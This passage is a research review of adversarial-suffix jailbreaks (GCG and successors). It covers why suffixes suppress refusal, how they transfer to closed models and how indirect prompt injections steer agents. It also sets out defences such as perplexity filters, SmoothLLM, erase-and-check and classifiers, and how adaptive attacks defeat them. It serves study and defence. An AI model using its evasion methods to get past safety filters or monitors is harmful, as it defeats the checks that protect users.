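| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

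Each number is the change in the logarithm of the odds of success when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages. For Qwen, a one-standard-deviation rise in suffix push multiplies the odds by about 21, which would raise an attack's chance of working from 1% to about 18%. Suffix push has the largest effect in every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity matters more. Orthogonal shift has a smaller effect in most cases, and it helps the attack in two models and hinders it in the other two.

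When the researchers used refusal connectivity as the only predictor, it had a significant effect in Vicuna alone. The definitions suggest why. The activation ends up at connectivity minus push, so for a given push, a request that starts further along the refusal direction also finishes further along it. But a request that starts further along also has further to fall, so it may tend to get a bigger push, which would hide the effect of connectivity until the regression accounts for both.

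A suffix made for one request works only slightly better on requests with a similar meaning than on other requests. Similarity of meaning explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, whereas the three quantities based on the refusal direction explained between 19% and 69%. The suffixes therefore don't seem closely tied to the subject of the request.

The correlation with suffix push may be less impressive than it looks. Researchers use the refusal direction because it tracks whether the model is about to refuse, so a suffix that works will almost inevitably show a large push, whatever caused it to work.

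Interventions are better evidence, and their effects were much smaller. Ball and colleagues had a model reword each request in ten ways. As they expected, versions with higher refusal connectivity were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, and even the larger one accounts for just 3% of the variation. The researchers also changed the GCG search to reward a larger push on Llama 3.2. At the best of six settings, successes rose from 552 to 855 in 40,000 attempts, or only about 2%. When the reward was too strong, successes fell below the original number. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 in 2,000 attempts at best. Choosing the best of six settings makes the gain look slightly larger than it is, particularly with counts this low.

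### Why the harder model gave better suffixes

Suffixes can also work on models other than the one used in the search. Ball and colleagues compared Llama 3.2, the hardest of their four models to jailbreak, with Qwen, the easiest. Suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2.

There are two plausible reasons why suffixes made for Llama 3.2 work on Qwen more often than Qwen's suffixes work on Llama 3.2. A suffix that overcomes strong refusals may have to produce a larger push, which would be more than enough for a weaker model. Or Qwen may be vulnerable to almost any suffix, while Llama 3.2 resists even most of those made for it. When suffixes made for Llama 3.2 were tried on Qwen, success was associated with a larger push and lower refusal connectivity, as it was for Qwen's own suffixes. Too few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 for the regression to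 find any association. The second reason could account for the whole difference even if the suffixes have no special property. Telling the two apart would require testing suffixes from several models on the same target.

### Do the explanations join up?

Together, the findings suggest that the suffix dominates the information reaching the template tokens, so less of it comes from the harmful request. The activation at those tokens would then move less far along the refusal direction, making the opening words of a refusal unlikely. Without that opening, shallow training would do little to prevent a harmful answer.

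The link between dominance and the refusal direction is the least tested part of this explanation. Ben-Tov and colleagues mostly measured the size of the suffix's contribution and left the question of which directions it strengthens for later work. They tried one direction, the average difference between successful and failed attacks, and the suffix's contribution along it predicted universality about as well as their main measure did. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined suffixes token by token and found certain critical tokens that affected the model's refusal features further on. Neither study traced the whole chain in a single set of attacks.

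It is also unclear whether a suffix makes a harmful request look harmless to the model or only prevents the refusal. Ball and colleagues treat the refusal direction as the model's representation of harm, but Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harm and refusal. They gave models harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, then asked whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to something like "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction still produced a "No". They also examined three kinds of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes, and found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without fully reversing the internal representation of harm. A detector that measures the harmfulness signal could therefore catch a harmful request that the model is about to answer.

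Refusal may involve more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks that the model can't do. The cosine similarity between them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Yet adding almost any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more and more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The main difference was in how the model worded its refusals.

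Removing directions gave different results. On a shared set of harmful prompts that the models had refused, removing a direction computed from one kind of refusal turned between 0% and 73.5% of the refusals into answers. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 69.5% to 87.1% of them into answers, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core, with more specialised features around it. *Minionese* (2026) describes a more complicated result from earlier work, in which families of directions, forming a cone, could each control refusal.

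If so, part of what Ball and colleagues count as orthogonal shift could be movement along other refusal directions, which might partly explain why its effect changes sign from model to model. Nobody has shown that the same geometry holds in the largest models. The studies by Ball, Ben-Tov, Zhao and Joad used models with between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, and all the suffixes in the Ball, Ben-Tov and Zhao studies came from GCG. These experiments require access to a model's activations, so for most commercial models only the developer could repeat them.

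## Do suffixes work on other models and on today's models?

GCG needs a model's weights, and the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep theirs private. An attacker can instead run the search on an open model and send the finished suffix to a closed one. This seemed to work well in 2023. Later results are much less consistent, and they depend on whether the attacker has the weights, only a closed interface, or only the chance to leave text where an agent will read it.

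### The 2023 results

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* tested transfer with 388 harmful requests. Running the search twice on two sizes of Vicuna and once on Vicuna together with Guanaco, another open chatbot, produced three suffixes. Joining these together made a fourth. The figures are percentages of requests that succeeded.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
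|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three joined | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of the four | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM 2 (a Google model of the time) and 2.1% on Claude 2. These correspond to the last row of the table, where a request counts as a success if any of the four suffixes works on it, except that the 84% doesn't match the table. Another passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. PaLM 2 was at a further disadvantage because its answers varied from run to run and the researchers counted a success if any of several answers complied.

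On GPT-4, the best single suffix in the table worked on 34.5% of the requests, and 8% worked with no suffix. The suffixes also tended to succeed on the same requests. All four together unlocked only 46.9%, whereas the three whose results appear in the table would have unlocked 1 − 0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758 = 65% if they had succeeded independently. Joining the suffixes into one long string worked less well on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the string and asked the user to clarify. Longer searches could also make a suffix less effective, because it became too closely fitted to the open models.

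The researchers suggested that GPT-3.5 was so exposed because Vicuna's developers had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's answers, making it a rough copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image models transfer much better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. The researchers proposed making similar copies of GPT-4 and Claude and testing whether attacks then transferred to those models more often. They also noted that Claude's chat interface seemed to have a filter that rejected some requests before they reached the model.

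### Attempts to repeat the transfer

Within months, *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GCG worked well on Vicuna 7B, the model used for the search, but much worse on other models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested whether suffixes transferred to 13 open models. They used the same three combinations of source models as the original GCG paper and made three suffixes from each.

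They measured how much a suffix adds:

gain = success rate with the suffix − success rate without it

They set negative gains to 0. By this measure, the better Vicuna suffix in the table gained 34.5 − 8.0 = 26.5 points on GPT-4. They also used a separate model, Llama Guard, to judge the answers.

Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco 7B, but the average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling 7B. The developers of those last three had used preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, while models such as Vicuna had learned only from example answers.

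Searching on the preference-trained models themselves didn't help much. Three suffixes made for Llama 2 13B Chat gained an average of 4 points on that model. Suffixes made for the 7B version failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. Two of the three suffixes made for both versions at once got no harmful answers from either.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4. They claim only that GCG doesn't find transferable suffixes reliably, not that none exist. The 2023 figures may well be right for the suffixes tested then, but another attacker who repeats the search shouldn't expect the same results.

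### Universal suffixes from a single request

If so much depends on luck, an attacker could run many searches and keep the best suffix. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, tried this. They ran GCG separately on each of 50 AdvBench requests and then tested every suffix on all 50. This gives three success rates, which a small invented example can illustrate:

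| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix made for request 1 | fails | works | works |
| Suffix made for request 2 | fails | works | fails |
| Suffix made for request 3 | works | fails | fails |

The individual rate counts each suffix only on its own request, so it is 1 in 3. The average rate counts every cell, so it is 4 in 9. The best universal rate is the success rate of the best single suffix, which is 2 in 3 for the first suffix.

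As in the example, Huang and colleagues found that the individual rate was lower than the best universal rate, even though each individual suffix is tailored to its request. The two rates were 34% and 88% on Llama 2, and 2% and 18% on Llama 3. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes were universal in this sense, but an attacker needs only one.

Choosing the best of 50 suffixes and scoring it on the same requests used to choose it inflates its success rate. The average rate involves no such choice, and it was also higher than the individual rate, which means that a suffix made for a different request was more likely to work than one made for the request being tested.

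The researchers offer three reasons. First, GCG stops far from the best possible suffix, so its results vary. When they repeated the search from ten random starts, the suffixes differed widely in how many requests they unlocked. Second, some requests consistently gave better suffixes than others. Third, the search may get stuck more easily when it optimizes for a request's own target than for a different one.

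The shared suffix also beat the tailored ones on Llama 2 in the original GCG results. A similar gap appears here without any shared search, so searching over many requests at once can't be the only reason for it.

The best suffixes also worked on some other open models, reaching 94% on Vicuna and 92% and 82% on two versions of Mistral, but they transferred poorly to Llama 2 and Llama 3.

Attackers can find universal suffixes without using gradients, and the suffixes can also work on models that aren't chatbots. *FlipJev* (2026) attacked Jev, a model that returns a verdict on a document, using only its outputs. It found one suffix for each of nine datasets, and these flipped the verdict on 114 of 264 documents (43%) that the search had not used. No verdicts flipped without a suffix or with a neutral note in its place. Searching for a separate suffix for each document flipped 32%, so here too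 the shared suffixes did better overall than the tailored ones.

### Open weights: does size protect a model?

Anyone who has a model's weights can search for a suffix directly on that model, so the suffix doesn't have to transfer from another one. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, did this on Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion. They used AdvBench and a set of coding requests that GPT-4o wrote, and ran every attack ten times.

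The figures are success rates in percent, measured in two ways. The older method counts any answer that lacks refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". The stricter one counts only answers that GPT-4o classifies as harmful.

| Model | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | AdvBench, GPT-4o as judge | Coding, no refusal phrase | Coding, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 93.3 | 62.6 | 92.7 | 66.1 |
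| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.7 | 39.9 | 80.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0 | – | 12.3 |

On AdvBench, the choice of scoring method changes Qwen's result by 31 points. It can also make a new attack look better than it is. When Tan and colleagues added randomness to GCG on Llama, the phrase-based figure rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, but the judge's figure stayed about the same. They didn't use the phrase method on GPT-OSS-20B because its written-out reasoning rarely contains the phrases.

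Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack, probably because the loss varies in a more complicated way and the search gets stuck. They didn't test that explanation, and three models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences. The models come from three developers who trained them differently, and GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers. To limit computation, they also used a small search, with about 20,000 evaluations per request compared with about 256,000 in a standard GCG run. A larger model may just need a longer search, in which case the 4.0% is partly a result of stopping early.

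Training clearly affects how well models of the same size resist suffixes. Meade and colleagues compared several models with 7 billion parameters and found that GCG broke models trained only on example answers faster and more often than preference-trained models. Some of the easily broken models had refused nearly everything on ordinary safety tests. SaferPaca, for example, gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of requests without a suffix.

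The coding results also have more than one possible explanation. Tan and colleagues suggest that harmful intent is harder for a model to recognise in code. But GPT-4o wrote the coding requests and judged the answers, and the requests may just have been milder than AdvBench's.

A model can also answer willingly but off topic. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for a universal suffix on each of three models. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B stopped refusing, but wrote about things like Marvel characters and fitness tips. On a scale from 0 (harmless or refused) to 1 (full harmful help), they averaged 0.049 and 0.026, compared with 0.281 for Llama 3.1 8B on new requests. Many of the Qwen answers would have counted as successes under a test that only checks for refusal phrases.

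Despite their low scores against GCG, the Qwen models were still vulnerable to a different attack. When Orgad and colleagues translated harmful requests into other languages and added a handwritten role-play instruction, the 32B model did worse than the 14B model, averaging 0.337 compared with 0.150.

In *Claudini*, however, AI agents rewrote white-box attacks and raised their success rate to 80% on an open safety classifier, up from at most 48%, and to 100% on a hardened 70-billion-parameter model, up from 82%.

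So a low rate can reflect a weak search as easily as a strong model. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) has a clean example. The target was a version of Llama 3 8B that developers had trained to resist instructions hidden in other text. A universal suffix from standard GCG never worked on it, even with the same computing budget as a stronger search called Checkpoint-GCG. The stronger search found one that worked 75.3% of the time on the first attempt. Someone who had run only GCG would have concluded that the defence was airtight. (How to test a defence against an attacker who adapts to it is a subject for the next section.)

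### Closed models

An attacker who can't search on a closed model depends on suffixes transferring from another model. Huang and colleagues made suffixes on Llama 3, chose the best one using 50 requests, and tested it on 50 new requests. Their version of the search, IRIS, adds a term that rewards moving away from the refusal direction.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
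| GCG | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GCG with IRIS | 86 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 14 | 60 | 56 |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90 | 52 | 86 | 76 |

(Figures are percentages of requests.)

The paper's abstract leads with the last row, along with 66% on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. But AutoDAN starts its search from a jailbreak that a person wrote, and it already reached 56% on GPT-4o without IRIS. The first two rows are the relevant ones for a string found from scratch. Plain GCG hardly worked on the GPT-4 models. Even with all 50 suffixes allowed per request, it reached only 2% on GPT-4o and 0% on o3-mini.

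Still, the rise from 2% to 22% on GPT-4o is substantial. The researchers computed the refusal direction inside Llama 3, whose weights are public, and avoiding it made suffixes more effective on GPT-4o, which outsiders can't inspect. This is indirect evidence that the two models refuse in similar ways.

GPT-3.5 is again unusually vulnerable. *TAO-Attack* made a universal suffix on Vicuna that succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its results on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models stayed low. This fits the idea that Vicuna is a copy of GPT-3.5. However, GCG with IRIS reached 86% on GPT-3.5 when optimized on Llama 3, which has no known link of that kind. Perhaps GPT-3.5 refuses weakly in general, and being copied made it somewhat easier to attack.

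Attacks were even less effective on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) compared several existing black-box methods, whose success rates ranged from 4% to 43% on GPT-4.1 but were all 0% on GPT-5. The paper's own attack, which works on meaning rather than exact wording, succeeded on 18.67% of requests to GPT-5. The comparison left out methods that need the model's weights, including GCG, and did not test suffixes transferred from an open model.

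A low attack success rate on a closed model is hard to interpret because it applies to the whole service, not just the model. Meade and colleagues mostly avoided drawing conclusions about closed models because the developer may have patched the model against published suffixes, and outsiders don't know what filters surround it. When Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 models, a filter in the interface rejected some prompts before they reached the model. It makes no difference to a user whether the filter or the model blocks a prompt, but a filter can change overnight, and the same model behind a different interface may not have one.

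Research on suffixes also lags well behind released models. *SALSA* (2026), which trains a model to generate suffixes, appeared in November and tested transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. None of the results above were measured on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon. Given the trend from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, a plain GCG suffix from a small open model is unlikely to work on them often. The trend is much weaker evidence that they would resist stronger searches, or attackers who can test thousands of variations on the model itself.

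### Suffixes in text that an agent reads

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides an instruction in an email, web page or document that an agent will later read. Suppose a user asks an assistant who else is coming to a networking event. The calendar entry contains an instruction to email a stranger "Hey, how is it going?", and the assistant sends the email. The email may contain nothing harmful that the assistant was trained to refuse, but the assistant still failed because it followed an instruction that didn't come from the user.

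Optimised tokens can make the agent more likely to follow the hidden instruction, but the attack is harder than in a chat window. The attacker may not know what the user will ask, and more text can follow the injection before the model answers. The tokenizer may also split the string into different tokens from the optimised ones once it is inside a calendar entry.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested such attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tools for email, banking, travel and team chat. AgentDojo checks whether the unwanted action happened, for example whether the email was sent, so no judge has to interpret the answer. The paper's version of GCG placed optimised tokens both before and after the instruction, and rejected any that changed when converted to text and back to tokens.

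Across 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3 4B, a small open model. TAP, a black-box method in which one language model writes injections and revises them after seeing the agent's response, succeeded 45.2% of the time. Hofer and colleagues attribute the difference to GCG's unstable search at practical budgets. TAP's injections are readable and often imitate urgent orders from an administrator. Injections made to work across many tasks did at least as well as those made for a single task, so not knowing the user's request hindered the attacker less than one might expect.

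Moving the injections to a different model reduced their success much more. Injections optimised on the small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Even when TAP could query GPT-5 directly, it succeeded only about 5% of the time, though that is still a high rate for an agent that reads thousands of emails and can send money.

Adversarial prompts can transfer better when they are optimised on a model closely related to the target. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) studied injections that enter an agent's long-term memory and take effect in a later session. The researchers optimised prompts against GPT-5 mini and used them unchanged on GPT-5, with no defences in place. The result depended on how the agent stored its memories. When the agent's memory retrieved passages of stored text, the prompts succeeded 80% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 70% on GPT-5. With a memory system called Mem0, success fell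 from 85% on GPT-5 mini to zero on GPT-5, probably because Mem0 requires more precisely formatted injections. The researchers expect that optimising against GPT-5 itself would work better, but querying it was too expensive for them to try.

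## Which defences stop crafted suffixes?

Several defences stop ordinary GCG suffixes almost completely. Some check the prompt before the model answers, some change the model, and others check the answer. But an attacker who knows about a defence can redesign the attack to get around it, which is called an adaptive attack. Few of the defences that researchers have tested against adaptive attacks have stopped them.

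### Flagging improbable text

GCG suffixes are usually gibberish, so a simple defence is to block improbable text. A perplexity filter runs the prompt through a language model and computes

perplexity = exp(−[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token n | all earlier tokens)] ÷ n)

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. If the model gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1 in 20, the prompt's perplexity is 20.

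*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the check with other defences and found that it added only 0.09 seconds per prompt and cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna 13B from 71% to 9%.

A long prompt can hide a suffix from a perplexity filter, because perplexity is calculated from the average negative log probability of the tokens. Suppose each token of ordinary text has a negative log probability of 3 and each suffix token has one of 10. A 15-token request with a 20-token suffix averages 7, which gives a perplexity of about 1,100. If 500 tokens of ordinary text come before the same suffix, the average is 3.27 and the perplexity is 26, barely above the 20 of the ordinary text alone. The filter can score the prompt in short stretches instead, but each stretch is another chance for a false alarm.

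Legitimate text can also have high perplexity, such as a list of part numbers, a block of code with unusual variable names, or a letter in a language that was rare in the filter model's training data. Lowering the threshold would stop more suffixes but would also block more legitimate prompts, such as an error log pasted in by a programmer. The operator has to measure false alarms on the service's own traffic to choose a sensible threshold.

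The filter doesn't stop readable attacks. AutoDAN, which writes fluent prompts, succeeded on 49% of requests to Vicuna both with and without the filter. An attacker who prefers GCG can search for suffixes that are both effective and readable by adding a penalty for improbable text to the loss.

### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that GCG suffixes are fragile. Randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%.

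SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and has the model answer all of them. A judge program classifies each answer as harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers from the majority group. It changes characters throughout the prompt because the presence and position of any suffix are unknown.

A simplified example with tokens instead of characters shows what the vote adds. Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens, each copy alters each token with probability 0.1, and any two changes break the attack. For one copy:

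- probability of no changes = 0.9^20 = 0.12
- probability of exactly one change = 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19 = 0.27
- probability of at least two changes = 1 − 0.12 − 0.27 = 0.61

With 11 copies, the defence works if at least six of them break the attack, and the probability of that is about 0.77. More copies would raise it further.

Voting helps only if a single altered copy of the prompt is more likely than not to break the attack. If breaking it takes three changes, one copy succeeds with probability 0.32, but a majority of 11 copies succeeds with probability 0.11, so voting makes the defence worse. Altering more of the prompt would fix this but also garble ordinary requests.

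Robey and colleagues' mathematical guarantee uses the same kind of calculation. It assumes that each suffix has a fixed breaking point, k, and that the attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters and found a gradual decline instead. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, random character swaps gave roughly

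success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

where k is the number of changed characters. Six changes leave a success rate of about 4.4%, and under this formula no number of changes takes it below 1.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose a weaker assumption, that the attack succeeds at most, say, 5% of the time after k changes. The guarantee then depends on a success rate measured on existing suffixes, which nobody had selected for surviving random changes. An attacker who selected for this could find suffixes that succeed more than 5% of the time, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

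In Robey and colleagues' own tests, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM with character swaps and more than six copies of the prompt cut both rates to below 1%. They also tried an adaptive attack. GCG can't compute a gradient through random character changes, so they ran it on a differentiable stand-in for the defence. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is only modest evidence of robustness, since the stand-in may have been a poor match and an attacker could use a search that needs no gradient.

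With ten copies, the model must generate ten answers to every prompt, including harmless ones. Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, also fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed. Robey and colleagues suggest a variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote comes out harmless, and report that it restores ordinary performance and is about as robust. The robustness is puzzling, because when a suffix breaks in the copies, the vote comes out harmless and the user would then get the model's answer to the intact attack.

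Du and colleagues ran standard attacks against SmoothLLM, WildGuard and a perplexity filter. WildGuard is a separate model that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless. The figures below are the attacks' success rates in percent, averaged over Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. Transfer is an attack related to GCG and built to work across models, and JSAA changes the suffix by trial and error.

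| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | WildGuard on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Transfer | 69 | 38 | 17 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 46 | 46 | 38 | 2 |
| JSAA | 85 | 85 | 51 | 0 |
| Added delay in seconds | – | 0.09 | 38.8 | 2.3 |

SmoothLLM works well against GCG, the attack that inspired it, but much less well against AutoDAN. Its result on JSAA ranges from 3% on Llama to 80% on Qwen. JSAA appears to be the same random search attack whose success rate Robey and colleagues had cut to near zero, so the result depends heavily on the model and the settings.

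A fluent jailbreak prompt can still work after a few typos, so a defence may need to change more of its wording. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random character changes with rewrites that preserve the meaning. Paraphrasing should remove a meaningless string and damage an ordinary request less than random typos do.

### Deleting the end of the prompt

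*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defence with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how fragile the suffix is. It deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

Suppose the gardening assistant has a filter that flags requests on other subjects. Someone sends "Write a limerick about trains" followed by three tokens of gibberish that get the full prompt past the filter. If the system also runs the filter on versions of the prompt with up to five tokens deleted, one of those versions is exactly "Write a limerick about trains". The filter flags that version, so the attack fails whatever the three tokens were.

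In general, if the filter flags a request on its own, erase-and-check will flag that request followed by any suffix of up to d tokens, where d is the maximum number it deletes. For a whole set of harmful requests:

share flagged with any suffix of up to d tokens ≥ share that the filter flags without a suffix

This covers suffixes that nobody has invented yet and suffixes optimised against erase-and-check itself. Kumar and colleagues could therefore certify a detection rate without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 requests held back from training. When they ran GCG against the DistilBERT filter without the deletions, 12 added tokens were enough to reduce its detection rate to zero.

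The certificate doesn't cover a suffix longer than d tokens, a harmful request that the filter would miss even without a suffix, or an attack that rewords the request. The 100% figure applies only to requests like those in AdvBench, which also supplied the training examples.

The certificate also doesn't cover false alarms, which the deletions can cause. For example, "How do I shoot my sister's wedding on film?" is harmless, but deleting the end can leave "How do I shoot my sister". To reduce false alarms, Kumar and colleagues included shortened versions of safe prompts in DistilBERT's training. With up to 20 deletions, the system passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. At those rates, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would block 20,000 to 30,000 of them.

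For suffixes, the number of checks grows linearly with the maximum number of tokens deleted, so deleting up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks. The number grows much faster if the attacker can put tokens elsewhere. For a 50-token prompt, checking for a block of up to 20 tokens at any position takes about 800 checks, and checking for up to six tokens scattered anywhere takes about 18 million. In the researchers' tests with DistilBERT, checking for two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt and checking for six took 28 seconds.

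The number of checks for a movable block also grows with the length of the prompt. An agent that reads a 100,000-token document would need about two million checks to cover 20-token insertions, and each check would run on a very long text. The certificate is therefore practical for short chat messages but not for injections hidden in documents. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions, which caught more than 90% of GCG prompts but did not provide the guarantee.

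### Training the model to resist

A developer can also train the model itself on attacks. In full adversarial training, a search finds a suffix that beats the current model, the developer trains the model to refuse that prompt, and the search starts again on the updated model. At 256,000 evaluations per suffix, a single round on 1,000 requests would take 256 million evaluations. A developer could avoid these repeated searches by training on a fixed collection of attacks instead.

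With circuit breakers, a method from 2024, the developer trains the model so that its internal activity is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful text. In principle, this should stop a harmful answer whatever prompt led to it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Against circuit breakers, they trained a language model to write jailbreaks and improve them from feedback. The model succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried. They also broke two models trained to resist prompt injection, with success rates of 96% and 100%.

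Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of altered images did not protect a classifier against new alterations. Training gave meaningful robustness only when it kept searching for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. The deeper safety training described earlier fits this pattern. It nearly stopped prefilling attacks, which resemble its training examples, but only weakened GCG.

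### Traps for the search

In February 2026, Du and colleagues proposed TrapSuffix, a defence that targets the attacker's search for a suffix. It briefly trains the model on 100 chosen trap strings that rarely occur in normal text. The training makes the attacker's loss lower for suffixes that contain a trap than for similar suffixes without one, and makes the gradient point towards traps. It also teaches the model to respond to traps with a harmless answer that isn't a refusal. A search that follows the loss should therefore either get stuck on suffixes that don't work or find a working suffix that contains a trap the defender can recognise.

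The abstract gives an average attack success rate below 0.01%, but the results table gives 0.01 as a proportion, which is 1%. That figure also excludes successful jailbreaks if the suffix contains a trap. Across five attacks on three models, 124 jailbreaks succeeded, of which 109 were traceable. Assuming each combination of attack and model was tested on all 100 requests, the models gave harmful answers in about 8% of attempts, which is still a large improvement on the 53% without a defence.

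A traceable jailbreak is harmless only if the operator blocks it, but blocking can also reject ordinary prompts. Du and colleagues suggest setting the tracing threshold so that about 80% of ordinary prompts fall at or below it. In their experiments the threshold was zero, so a single trap token was enough to flag a prompt. This approach might flag up to a fifth of ordinary prompts, which is acceptable for an investigator looking for leads but not for automatic blocking.

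The researchers also tested attackers who knew the traps and avoided them. GCG on Qwen failed on all 25 requests, even when the attacker knew every trap, and longer searches didn't help. Without the defence, GCG had succeeded on 16% of a set of 25. With so few requests, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. The test also covered only GCG, the kind of search that the traps are meant to misdirect. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the defence isn't designed for attacks based on meaning, which don't search iteratively for a suffix.

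### Classifiers around the model

Many services run separate classifiers alongside the model. An input classifier checks the prompt, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user receives it. An output classifier has an advantage against suffixes because a gibberish string may make a prompt hard to classify, but a harmful answer has to be readable to be useful.

In Du and colleagues' comparison, WildGuard let through almost no attacks in either position. It did as well as TrapSuffix and also worked against readable attacks, but it needed about 29 gigabytes of additional memory and more than two seconds per prompt. Llama Guard, a similar classifier, still let through about a quarter of the attacks, so the choice of classifier matters a lot.

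These attacks targeted only the model, but a classifier is also a neural network, and an attacker who can observe its decisions can search for text that it misjudges. Nasr and colleagues did this with four prompt-injection detectors. Their attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office instructions, such as a note that company policy required deleting a certain file after each calendar change. A detector strict enough to catch such a note would also flag many genuine instructions.

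### When the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., USENIX Security 2026) is the broadest adaptive test of these defences. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

They used four kinds of attack. The first was GCG, which follows the gradient. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks over many attempts. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts and another model scored the results. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

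People did best. For each of 29 combinations of task, model and defence, at least one participant succeeded, while the evolutionary search succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries per combination. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could try each combination and the search had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

Nasr and colleagues used gradient search on only one defence, RPO, which adds optimised protective text to the prompt. Gradient search had a 96% success rate, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. They still consider it unreliable on language models and recommend attacks that work directly on text. One successful attack on RPO was a readable story about a scientist in a spy thriller.

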